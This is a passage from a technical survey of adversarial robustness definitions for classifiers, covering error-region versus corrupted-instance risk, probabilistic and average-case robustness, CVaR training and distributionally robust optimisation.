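Whether this is sensible depends on what the perturbation represents. Suppose x is the temperature of a storeroom, and label 1 means that the room is too warm. If the room is at 4.8 degrees but a faulty thermometer shows 5.2, the alarm should stay silent, but the perfect rule triggers it. The corrupted-instance definition correctly counts this as a mistake, although no rule based only on the reading could avoid all such mistakes. If the room itself has warmed to 5.2 degrees, the alarm should sound, and only the error-region definition counts that as correct.

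### Long hypotheses and short targets

Diochnos and colleagues studied how much the definitions can differ, using a problem simple enough for explicit formulas. An input is a string of n bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ (the Hamming distance). The true rule c is a monotone conjunction, which outputs 1 exactly when every bit on a certain list is 1. The learned rule f, or hypothesis, is also a monotone conjunction but may have a different list. The lengths of the two lists are |c| and |f|.

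If the lists share m bits, with u further bits only on the true list and w only on the learned one, the clean error is (2ᵘ + 2ʷ − 2) / 2ᵐ⁺ᵘ⁺ʷ. The theorems on expected distance are:

- Under prediction change, it is exactly |f|/2 + 2^(−|f|).
- Under corrupted instance, it lies between |f|/4 and |f| + 1/2.
- Under error region, it is infinite if f = c, and otherwise lies between min(|f|, |c|)/16 and min(|f|, |c|) + 1.

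The prediction-change formula comes from counting zeros. To change an output from 0 to 1, an attacker must flip every 0 among the bits on the learned list, and a random string has |f|/2 of them on average. This average counts no flips for strings with no zeros on the list, but changing their output from 1 to 0 takes one flip, which adds the small extra term.

Now suppose the learned list contains all 100 input bits and the true list contains only 20 of them. A random string has about 50 zeros, so changing the output of f takes about 50 flips. But only about 10 of these zeros are on the true list. Flipping those 10 makes the true label 1, while f still outputs 0 because of the other zeros. The attacker therefore reaches the error region with a fifth as many flips. The clean error is about 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million, which is too small to reveal this vulnerability.

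FIND-S, a standard learning algorithm, produces this situation. It starts with all the bits on its list and removes any bit that is 0 in a training example with label 1. Diochnos and colleagues ran it with n = 100 and 7,232 training examples, for 30 lengths of the true list and 500 runs per length. When the true list has 20 or more bits, the sample almost never contains an example with label 1, so the hypothesis keeps all 100 bits. The measured distance was then about 50 under prediction change and corrupted instance, but about |c|/2 under error region. For true lists of up to 8 bits, FIND-S found the exact rule, so the error-region distance was infinite.

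The second algorithm they tested, the swapping algorithm, improves a list of bits step by step, adding, removing or exchanging bits. With their settings, the list could have at most 8 bits, so the hypothesis was never longer than the target. For targets of 20 to 99 bits, all three distances were nearly equal.

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default and use it to prove limits on every classifier. The conjunction results show that an error can be close to an input even when the nearest changed prediction is far away, but they don't show how often this happens in neural networks, whose inputs are nothing like uniformly random bits.

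### Exact in the ball and constant in the ball

Learning theorists use different names for two of these definitions. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls corrupted-instance risk "constant-in-the-ball" risk, because f must give the original label throughout the ball around x. It calls error-region risk "exact-in-the-ball" risk, because f must equal c throughout the ball. Neither risk is always larger than the other. Exact-in-the-ball risk is larger for the classifier that switches at 6, and constant-in-the-ball risk is larger for the perfect classifier.

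Minimising constant-in-the-ball risk can favour a wrong classifier over the true one. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, proves that when an attacker can flip one bit of a uniformly random string, always answering 0 has a lower risk than the true monotone conjunction. For a conjunction of three bits, the constant rule is wrong only when all three are 1, which has probability 1/8. The true rule changes its output under some single flip whenever at most one of the three bits is 0, which has probability 4/8. Something similar happens in the threshold example once the perturbation limit exceeds 2.5. At a limit of 3, the perfect classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of 0.60, compared with 0.50 for the constant one.

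The true rule always has zero exact-in-the-ball risk, but this definition makes learning harder. Gourdeau and colleagues require an algorithm to reach low risk, with high probability, from a number of random examples that grows at most polynomially with n. They prove that if the data may have any distribution, this is impossible for every non-trivial class of rules, even against an attacker who flips a single bit. (A trivial class has at most two rules, which disagree on every input.)

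For example, suppose the true label is either the first bit or the second, and these two bits are always equal in the data. A learner cannot tell from any sample, however large, which rule is correct. But after an attacker flips one of the two bits, the rules give different labels, so any hypothesis must be wrong under one of them. Its risks under the two rules therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of those risks is 1/2 or more.

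Gourdeau contrasts this with results by Montasser and colleagues, who obtained guarantees for constant-in-the-ball risk that hold for every distribution. Their method adds the perturbed versions of each training input to the sample and gives them the input's original label. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, the learner doesn't know the right labels for these added inputs.

Gourdeau and colleagues show that monotone conjunctions are efficiently learnable against an attacker who can flip on the order of log n bits, provided the strings are uniformly random or come from a wider family of distributions in which neighbouring strings have similar probabilities. Under the uniform distribution, they are not efficiently learnable if the number of flips grows faster than log n. Gourdeau's thesis shows that a learner facing ρ flips needs at least 2^(κρ) examples for any κ below 2, once ρ and n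 are large enough.

The reason is similar to the problem with FIND-S. Suppose two possible true rules have separate lists of 20 bits, and an attacker can flip 10 bits. Even with 363,000 random examples, there is about an even chance that every example has the label 0 under both rules, in which case the learner can't tell the rules apart. Yet for at least about half of all strings, 10 flips are enough to make the rules disagree.

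### Perturbations that change the true label

If an input is an error under the error-region definition but not under the corrupted-instance definition, the perturbation has changed the true label but the classifier still predicts the original one. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for such failures and did not limit the size of the perturbation. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues added a limit in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). Without a limit, such examples are trivial to find, because any ordinary 3 that a network misclassifies as an 8 counts as an extreme alteration of some 8.

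Training for low corrupted-instance risk can produce these failures. If the perturbation set of an 8 contains images that people would read as a 3, the training objective still rewards the network for answering 8. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that classifiers trained to resist norm-bounded attacks were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended classifiers were.

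Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits, using people to determine the true labels. For each digit, their program searched for the most similar training image of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and then altered the digit to look more like that image, within a fixed limit. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

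With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, 21% of the program's alterations and 26% of the handmade ones succeeded. At a limit of 0.4, 37% and 88% succeeded. On images whose label had changed within the 0.3 limit, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained for that limit never did. These percentages come from few images, but networks trained against larger perturbations also did worse on such images.

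The clearest example was a certified network with a proof that, for 87% of test digits, it would give the correct original label after any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human label only 63% of the time. On the handmade ones, it matched the human label only 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it is about corrupted-instance risk, and the label it guarantees is wrong for many of these images.

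According to Tramèr and colleagues, such a network does well on ordinary test digits because the dataset is narrow. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, so ambiguous shapes between an 8 and a 3 are rare, and crude features can predict the label. The number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8 in MNIST, and it still works after changes of 0.4 per pixel, but it would probably be little use for handwriting in general. Training on shifted and rotated digits reduced the problem, though networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than undefended ones.

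To avoid label changes altogether, a distance would have to place every input closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different one. Ordinary distance doesn't do this even in the threshold example, where 4.9 is closer to 5.1 than to 1. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that meets this requirement is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because with that distance and one labelled example from each class, one could classify any new input perfectly by finding the nearest example.

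A more modest remedy is to vary the size of the perturbation set. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes a robust loss whose radius adapts to the margin between classes in the data. This loss still doesn't cover large changes that preserve the label, such as replacing the background of a photograph. According to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), it is an open question whether robustness to small perturbations transfers to large, label-preserving ones.

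Labels can also change at the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 (about 0.03), which is small compared with the MNIST limits. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that was 73.71% accurate under attack, then had three people and GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked test images that the network got wrong. They counted an image as valid if at least two of these four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network, often because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class.

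Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49%. If people would label all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be about 90%, so 100% is not a realistic target for this benchmark. The exact numbers are uncertain because all three people belonged to the research team and CIFAR-10 images are hard to recognize even without an attack. But average accuracy on the unaltered versions of the same 2,629 images was 25% higher, so blurry originals don't explain most of the effect.

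Other attacks leave the labels intact. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified photographs overlaid with geometric masks with above 93% accuracy at every difficulty level. These photographs were larger and came from ten easily distinguished classes, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues optimised tiny pictures against a highly robust network. They cite earlier evidence that attacks on such networks are more likely to mislead people, so invalid images may become a bigger problem as defences improve.

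### Which definition to use

Error-region risk depends on the true labels of perturbed inputs, but datasets contain labels only for the original inputs. Wang, Webb and Rainforth call this risk "typically not measurable" and use the corrupted-instance definition instead. Diochnos and colleagues reply that a definition should capture what we want to know, and that the other two definitions can still serve as approximations when labels are missing.

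The corrupted-instance and error-region tests can disagree about x′ only if c(x′) ≠ c(x), so the two risks differ by at most the probability that some allowed perturbation changes the true label. In the threshold example, this probability is 0.10. The risks differ by 0.05 for the classifier that switches at 6, and by the full 0.10 for the perfect classifier. Human studies of attacked images can show that the probability of a label change is substantial, but not that it is small, because they only cover the perturbations that someone tried.

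A learner could also ask for more labels. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, found that asking for the true labels of inputs near the training examples is not enough for conjunctions of uniformly random bits. The number of examples and queries still grows exponentially with the number of bits the attacker can flip. Asking whether f and c agree everywhere within a given radius of a training example, and receiving a counterexample if they don't, is more useful. This makes learning possible for some classes without assumptions about the distribution if the radius equals the attacker's limit, but such learning remains impossible for many classes if the radius is smaller. People can only approximate such answers and may not understand some of the queries. The paper mentions an earlier experiment on handwritten characters in which the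 algorithm's queries often looked meaningless to the human labellers.

*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) describes another option, which ignores perturbations that change the label, as Tibo and colleagues' type 3 score does. This option gives a risk of 0.15 for the classifier that switches at 6 and 0 for the perfect one, but it misses invariance-based examples and still requires knowing which perturbations preserve the label.

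The choice should depend on what the correct output is after the perturbation:

- If no allowed perturbation changes the true label, use corrupted-instance risk. It equals error-region risk and needs only the original labels.
- If the perturbation distorts the measurement of something that stays the same, as with the faulty thermometer, use corrupted-instance risk even where labels change with the reading. Zero risk may then be unattainable.
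- If the perturbation changes the thing itself, use error-region risk, and have people label a sample of perturbed inputs.
- If label-changing perturbations are outside the claim, count only those that preserve the label, and say how you identified them.
- If there are no labels at all, or only stability matters, use prediction-change risk. Where the clean error is known, adding it gives an upper bound on corrupted-instance risk, by the same reasoning as in Tibo and colleagues' Proposition 6. For the classifier that switches at 6, the bound is 0.20 and the true value 0.15.

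## Requiring correctness for all perturbations, for most, or on average

Choosing a perturbation set and a test for errors still leaves open how many perturbations of an input a classifier must get right. Take the corrupted-instance test, which compares every output with the original label y, and suppose that a noise distribution r gives the probability of each change δ in the perturbation set S. The local error rate of f at an input x is then

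q(x) = P[f(x + δ) ≠ y], for δ drawn from r.

There are three common ways to turn this into a risk for the whole classifier:

average-case risk = E[q(x)]

probabilistic risk = P[q(x) > ρ]

worst-case risk = P[f(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ in S]

The average-case risk is the probability of a mistake when both the input and the noise are random. The worst-case risk is the adversarial risk, which does not depend on the noise distribution r. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) defines a probabilistic risk that counts an input as a failure only if more than a fraction ρ of its perturbations cause errors. Setting ρ = 0 gives the worst-case risk, except that it ignores errors with zero probability under r, such as a single misclassified point in a ball.

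In the threshold example with uniform noise, the average-case risk is 0.10 and the worst-case risk is 0.15, as calculated earlier. The probabilistic risk is 0.15 − ρ/10. The local error rate q is 1 for inputs from 5 to 5.5, falls steadily to 0 at 6.5, and is 0 everywhere else. At ρ = 0.1, for example, the inputs between 5 and 6.4 fail, so the probabilistic risk is 0.14.

The shape of the noise distribution matters as well as its range. If every shift is 0.5, to the left or right with equal probability, then q is 0.5 for all inputs from 5.5 to 6.5. The average-case risk is still 0.10, but the probabilistic risk at ρ = 0.1 rises to 0.15. People often don't know the noise distribution, and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimator for such cases.

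### Ignoring the worst few perturbations

For losses other than 0 and 1, Robey and colleagues define the ρ-essential supremum (ρ-ess sup). It is the smallest number u such that the loss exceeds u with probability at most ρ. In other words, discard the fraction ρ of perturbations with the highest losses and take the highest loss that remains. With 100 equally likely perturbations, all with different losses, and ρ = 0.05, this is the sixth-highest loss. Probabilistically robust learning puts this quantity in place of the maximum in the min-max objective:

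minimise over θ: E[ρ-ess sup over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

The ρ-ess sup is hard to optimise directly, so they train on an upper bound from finance, the conditional value at risk (CVaR). This is the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations, or the mean of the five highest losses in the example. It equals the ordinary average at ρ = 1 and approaches the maximum as ρ approaches 0. For the 0–1 loss it is min(q/ρ, 1), a formula that Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It begins with a boundary*, use to analyse the method. CVaR can also be written as

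CVaR = min over α of: α + E[max(L − α, 0)]/ρ.

The best α is the ρ-ess sup itself. The training algorithm therefore estimates α for each input and then updates the network:

1. Draw M random perturbations of the input from r and compute the network's loss on each.
2. Find the share of these losses that are at least α. Raise α if the share is above ρ, and lower it if the share is below ρ.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 a fixed number of times, so that α settles near the level that only a fraction ρ of losses exceed.
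4. Update θ to reduce the average of max(L − α, 0)/ρ over the batch. Perturbations with a loss below α have no effect on this update.

The algorithm's inner search is a convex problem over one number per input, whatever the network, whereas PGD has to search over thousands of pixel values with no guarantee of finding the maximum. But the algorithm can only learn from the perturbations it samples, and with M = 100 samples per input and ρ = 0.01, the worst 1% is a single sample.

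Robey and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), using uniform noise in an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other two. The table gives the accuracy they measured in 2022. In it, "99% of noise" means the share of images with a local error rate of at most 0.01.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | Average under noise | 99% of noise | PGD attack |
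|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.37% | 98.82% | 96.66% | 0.01% |
| MNIST | Adversarial (PGD) | 99.16% | 99.10% | 98.34% | 94.45% |
| MNIST | Probabilistic | 99.32% | 99.25% | 98.54% | 26.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | Probabilistic | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |
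| SVHN | Ordinary | 94.44% | 94.28% | 89.42% | 2.72% |
| SVHN | Adversarial (PGD) | 91.19% | 91.29% | 83.82% | 44.89% |
| SVHN | Probabilistic | 95.00% | 94.81% | 91.74% | 3.11% |

On CIFAR-10, the new method scored 5.65 percentage points higher on the "99% of noise" measure than the best of the other methods they tried, which reached 82.90%. It kept nearly all of the clean accuracy, but under attack it did no better than ordinary training. Lowering ρ, which they had chosen by cross-validation, improved accuracy under attack but reduced clean accuracy. *PRBench* (2025) has since provided a standard benchmark for probabilistic robustness.

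### Why a small tolerance makes the requirement so much easier

In their main theorem, Robey and colleagues show how a classifier can satisfy a probabilistic requirement with almost no loss of accuracy. They assume two classes in d dimensions, each normally distributed with unit variance, one centered at μ and the other at −μ. The classifier is linear, and the noise is uniform in a Euclidean ball of radius ε, with ε smaller than ‖μ‖.

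A linear boundary near an input cuts a cap off the ball around it. The cap contains a fraction ρ of the noise when the boundary is at a distance of about

v = ε·Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ)/√d

from the input, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A correctly classified input passes the test if it is at least this far from the boundary. For 3,072 dimensions and ρ = 0.01, v is only 0.042ε, whereas the worst-case test requires the full distance ε.

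As d grows with ε and ρ fixed, v shrinks to zero. The lowest probabilistic risk of any linear classifier then exceeds the lowest possible clean error by an amount of order 1/√d. At ρ = 0, however, the difference does not shrink. For example, suppose the classes are equally common, ‖μ‖ = 2, ε = 1 and d = 3,072. The clean error is then 2.3%, the probabilistic risk at ρ = 0.01 is 2.5%, and the worst-case risk is 15.9%. A similar result holds for linear regression.

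When the classes are equally common, the same linear classifier minimises all three risks, so even the worst-case requirement does not reduce clean accuracy. The theorem therefore does not prove that probabilistic robustness improves clean accuracy over worst-case robustness. It compares a robust risk with a clean error, and the two converge because exempting 1% of the noise removes almost all of the required distance.

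A second theorem concerns the number of training examples needed for the lowest risk on the sample to be close to the lowest true risk. It assumes the 0–1 loss and a noise distribution that has a density and covers the whole perturbation set. For every ρ₀ between 0 and 1/2, there is a class of classifiers for which this number is proportional to log₂(1/ρ₀) at ρ = 0, but no larger than in ordinary learning if ρ is between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀. Each of these classifiers outputs 1 except on tiny patches, which fill at most a fraction ρ₀ of any perturbation set. With a tolerance of ρ₀ or more, the patches don't affect the risk, so all the classifiers have the same risk and there is nothing to learn. For ρ₀ = 0.01, this reduces the number of training examples needed by roughly a factor of 8.

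That result is about one constructed class. In *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022) constructed others with the opposite behaviour. For every ρ below 1, they gave a class that is easy to learn in the ordinary sense. However, no algorithm that has to pick a classifier from that class can guarantee near-optimal probabilistic risk, however many examples it sees. All the classifiers in the class err on a shared patch that contains exactly a fraction ρ of the noise, so any further error makes the input count as a failure.

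The sharp cutoff at ρ causes this problem. Raman and colleagues prove that, for every class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, the problem disappears if the loss is a Lipschitz function of q, which means it cannot change abruptly as q changes. The CVaR formula min(q/ρ, 1) is Lipschitz when ρ is positive.

### When a mistake costs nothing

Oddly, the cutoff can also exclude errors on unperturbed inputs from the probabilistic risk. Suppose the threshold classifier also outputs 0 on a narrow stripe from 8 to 8.05. This raises the clean error from 0.10 to 0.105, and the worst-case risk from 0.15 to 0.255, because a shift can take any input between 7.5 and 8.55 into the stripe. Yet the probabilistic risk at ρ = 0.1 stays at 0.14 because no input near the stripe has a local error rate above 0.05. The same is true of the inputs inside the stripe, which the classifier mislabels even without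 noise.

Bungert and colleagues discovered this flaw and proposed counting an input as a failure if the classifier mislabels it or if q(x) is above ρ. This corrected risk can never fall below the clean error. For the original threshold classifier, without the stripe, the values are:

| ρ | Probabilistic risk | Corrected risk | CVaR of the 0–1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.145 |
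| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.105 |

Robey and colleagues wanted a risk that moves between the average and worst cases as ρ changes. They state that ρ = 1/2 gives the average-case risk if the noise is symmetric. This is true for the classifier in the table, but with the stripe added the average-case risk is 0.105 while the probabilistic risk at ρ = 1/2 is still 0.10, because symmetric noise doesn't make the losses symmetric. CVaR equals the average-case risk at ρ = 1, but that risk is averaged over noisy inputs and need not equal the clean error. Bungert and colleagues prove that adding their correction to CVaR gives a family of risks whose lowest achievable value ranges from that of the adversarial risk to that of the clean risk, if the formula min(q/ρ, 1) is also used for ρ above 1.

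### Averages over noise and over pairs of inputs

Wang, Webb and Rainforth argue for using the average. Their "statistically robust risk" is the expected loss over both the data and the noise, and with the 0–1 loss it is the average-case risk. Their example is a network that diagnoses diseases from medical images, to which scanners add random noise. One network might withstand every perturbation on 80% of images but often misclassify the other 20% when noise is added. They would prefer a network that is right under 95% of random perturbations overall, even if it withstands every perturbation on far fewer images.

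Training for the average takes no more compute than ordinary training, because it adds one random perturbation to each input and then proceeds as usual. One sample gives a very poor estimate of q(x) for a single image, but the estimation errors largely cancel over a big dataset. Inputs with a high local error rate also contribute most of the average, and they are easy to detect by sampling.

The average failure rate does not show how failures are distributed across inputs. If it is 0.05, the probabilistic risk at ρ = 0.01 is 0.05 when 5% of the inputs fail under every perturbation, but 1 when every input fails under 5% of its perturbations.

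A low average loss does limit the local error rate of an individual input. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, prove a lower bound on 1 − q(x) in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. One is the noise distribution, and the other favours inputs with a high loss. Substituting their definitions gives a simpler statement:

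q(x) ≤ (average cross-entropy under noise) / γ,

where γ is the lowest cross-entropy at which the classifier makes an error. This is Markov's inequality. An error means that the network gives the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, so γ is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. If the average loss around an image is 0.05, at most 7.2% of the noise can cause an error.

Their training method estimates the gradient of this average from adversarial examples. Because the attack pushes these examples towards high loss, the method corrects for the bias by weighting each one in proportion to exp(−c·loss), where c is a constant, so that the examples with the highest loss count least. Zhang and colleagues report that the method consistently improved probabilistic robustness, and that this weighting could also help ordinary PGD training.

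*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) proposes a different min-max objective. The inner step searches for the widest region of errors near an input, and training uses the point at the region's centre. A wide region with moderate losses contributes more to q(x) than the kind of narrow region with a very high peak that PGD looks for. Zhao leaves the design of an efficient algorithm for this search to future work.

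All of these definitions perturb one input at a time. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead draw two inputs x and x′ independently from the data distribution and require that

P[‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ k·‖x − x′‖, given ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ] ≥ 1 − ε.

Here f(x) is a continuous output, such as a list of class probabilities. Among pairs of realistic inputs within a distance δ of each other, at most a fraction ε may have outputs that differ by more than k times the distance between the inputs.

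Suppose the threshold classifier assigns label 1 a probability of 0 below 6 and 1 from 6 upward. With k = 1 and δ = 0.5, a close pair violates the condition exactly when one input is below 6 and the other is not, which happens for 2.6% of close pairs. The perfect classifier, which switches at 5, has the same violation rate because the definition doesn't use the true labels.

Drawing both inputs from the data rules out perturbations that would never occur in practice. But two independently drawn photographs are almost never close together, so checking the condition requires a model of the data distribution that can supply close pairs. Mangal and colleagues suggest using a standard distribution if the real one is unknown. They give an algorithm for this check but report no experiments.

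### From errors in noise to the nearest adversarial example

The distance v in Robey and colleagues' theorem is closely related to an earlier formula from Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019). *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* assumes that noise leaves the true label unchanged. The formula describes a correctly classified input x₀ to which Gaussian noise is added, with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The classifier's errors are taken to fill a half-space, the region beyond a flat boundary at distance a from x₀.

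Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can take the input across. This part is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of dimensions. The error rate under noise is therefore μ = Φ(−a/σ), which gives

a = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ).

Here μ is an error rate, whereas in Robey and colleagues' theorem it is the class centre. For σ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so the nearest error is at a distance of 0.233. The typical length of the noise is σ√n for n coordinates, which is 0.17 in three dimensions and 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image. A CIFAR-10 classifier that is right for 99% of such noise can therefore have an error about 24 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy image is.

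A neural network's errors do not fill a half-space, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the σ that gave a 1% error rate and used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the predicted line. The largest deviations came from an adversarially trained network, whose nearest detected errors were farther away than predicted.

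The formula can also be far off for a single image. For a picture of a panda, 0.1% of noise samples at σ = 0.08 led to the label "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189, but another attack found an error with a different label at only 0.024.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality bounds the median distance from noisy versions of x₀ to the nearest error, whatever the shape of the error set. If the error rate under noise is μ, with μ below 1/2, then at least half of the noisy versions are within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A half-space has the largest median distance of any error set with the same μ.

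This guarantee covers noisy images, not the clean image x₀. Suppose a classifier is wrong only at points more than 5.71 from x₀, in 3,072 dimensions with σ = 0.1. About 1% of noisy images are that far from x₀, so μ is again 0.01. Half of the noisy images are within about 0.165 of an error, which satisfies the inequality, but the clean image has no errors within 5.71. The evidence that clean images have nearby errors comes from Ford and colleagues' experiments, not from the inequality.

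They also found an exception in the other direction. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resists small ℓ∞ changes, but under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 it was 78.2% accurate, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Earlier work had observed that the adversarially trained network seems to convert grey pixels to black or white, which removes small changes but helps little against larger ones.

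### Who chooses the perturbation

An attacker will look for the perturbations that a tolerance of ρ exempts. Adding the stripe to the threshold classifier leaves its probabilistic risk at ρ = 0.1 unchanged but lets an attacker exploit another 10.5% of inputs. On CIFAR-10, PGD fooled the probabilistically trained network on almost every image, even though the network withstood 99% of the noise on most of them. The half-space formula suggests that ρ would have to be very small to prevent this. According to Ford and colleagues, even with noise of σ = 0.6, keeping errors more than 5.0 away requires an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵.

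Defenders of probabilistic robustness reply that many systems have no attacker. Mangal and colleagues think a failure on a very unlikely input may be acceptable in a non-malicious setting. Zhao argues that safety in such settings requires only that the risk of failure be below an acceptable threshold. This argument is good for scanner noise or an imperfect camera, provided that the noise assumed in the robustness claim resembles the noise in use. In those cases, worst-case training would lower clean accuracy, by about ten percentage points in the CIFAR-10 results, to prevent errors that hardly ever occur.

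The acceptable threshold depends on how often the system draws new noise. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour, so with independent noise and a failure rate of one in a million, the system would fail about once every nine hours. At ρ = 0.01, an input can pass the test even if one in a hundred noisy versions of it fails. Someone who can retry could exploit this without gradients or skill, since 100 random attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one error.

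## Perturbing the data distribution instead of single inputs

A new camera or hospital replaces one population of inputs with another, rather than altering each input within a fixed limit. Some inputs may differ a lot from before and others hardly at all. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the worst-case form of Hanselle and colleagues' scheme, minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution Q in an ambiguity set U around a reference distribution P. Three choices of U are common.

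A Wasserstein ball around P contains the distributions Q that can be reached from P by moving probability mass a limited distance. A coupling pairs original examples (x, y), distributed as P, with shifted examples (x′, y′), distributed as Q. W1(P, Q) is the smallest average distance between paired examples over all couplings, W2(P, Q) is the smallest root-mean-square distance, and W∞(P, Q) is the smallest maximum distance. Setting the distance between examples with different labels to infinity keeps the labels fixed.

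A KL ball around P limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(q/p) under Q, where q and p are the densities of Q and P. Q cannot give any probability to inputs that P never produces. A KL ball around a finite training sample therefore contains only reweightings of the training examples, whereas a Wasserstein ball also contains distributions over new inputs.

Group weights are more restrictive. The data come in known groups, such as hospitals, and U contains mixtures of these groups in different proportions.

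### Adversarial risk is the worst error in a W∞ ball

Limiting the largest move gives the same risk as perturbing inputs one at a time. For a fixed classifier f,

P[f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ within ε of x] = max over Q with W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε of Q[f(x) ≠ y],

provided that the labels stay fixed. A short proof by Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, shows that each side is at least as large as the other.

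1. Take each input that has an error within ε, and move it to such an error. Leave all other inputs where they are. The resulting distribution Q is in the ball, because no input moved farther than ε and no label changed. Its error is exactly the adversarial risk, so the right-hand side is at least as large as the left.
2. Now take any Q in the ball. Some coupling pairs every shifted input x′ with an original x that has the same label and is at most ε away. If f is wrong at x′, then x has an error within ε. The error under Q is therefore no larger than the adversarial risk.

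The same argument works for other losses if the highest loss within ε replaces an error. Khim and Loh assume that the loss is continuous or takes finitely many values, so that a worst point exists. In step 2 they also have to construct the coupling as a limit, because the definition of W∞ only guarantees couplings whose largest move is arbitrarily close to ε.

So a classifier with low adversarial risk is also robust to every distribution shift that moves each input by at most ε and preserves its label. The equality applies to corrupted-instance risk, not error-region risk, because under the error-region definition an input that crosses the true boundary gets a new label, and this W∞ ball doesn't allow labels to change.

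### Three kinds of attacker

Researchers have described the attacker in several ways, and it isn't obvious that they all lead to the same risk. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, compare three attackers with the same budget ε:

- A transport-map attacker has a fixed rule for each label, which sends every input x to one point within ε.
- A Markov-kernel attacker may choose the new point at random, so the same x can end up in different places.
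- A W∞ attacker chooses a new distribution of inputs for each label, within W∞ distance ε of the old one.

A fixed rule is a special case of a random one, and every random rule produces some distribution in the W∞ ball. This gives the ordering

transport-map risk ≤ Markov-kernel risk ≤ W∞ risk.

In an earlier paper, Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, had proved that the second inequality is an equality. The later paper gives conditions under which these risks also equal the pointwise risk, meaning the expected worst loss within ε of each input:

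| Loss | Condition | Risks that are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1, two classes | Decision region is a Borel set, probabilities extended to more sets | Pointwise, transport-map, W∞ |
| 0–1, two classes | Decision region in Euclidean space has a well-defined volume | Pointwise, W∞ |
| General | Upper semi-analytic in the input | Pointwise, W∞ |
| General | Upper semi-continuous in the input | All four |

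Borel sets are the sets built from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Upper semi-analyticity is a weak condition that every Borel measurable loss satisfies. Upper semi-continuity is stricter and requires that the loss at a point is never below the limit of the losses at nearby points.

The threshold example meets the first condition. A fixed rule that moves every input between 6 and 6.5 down by 0.5 already gives an error of 0.15, so neither random moves nor a free choice of distribution can help the attacker.

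Without these conditions, the adversarial risk may be undefined. It is the probability that an input lies within ε of an error, and only measurable sets have probabilities. Pydi and Jog prove that for every positive ε there is a Borel set whose ε-expansion (all points within ε of some point in the set) is not a Borel set. Strictly speaking, a classifier with such a decision region has an undefined adversarial risk, even though its clean error is defined.

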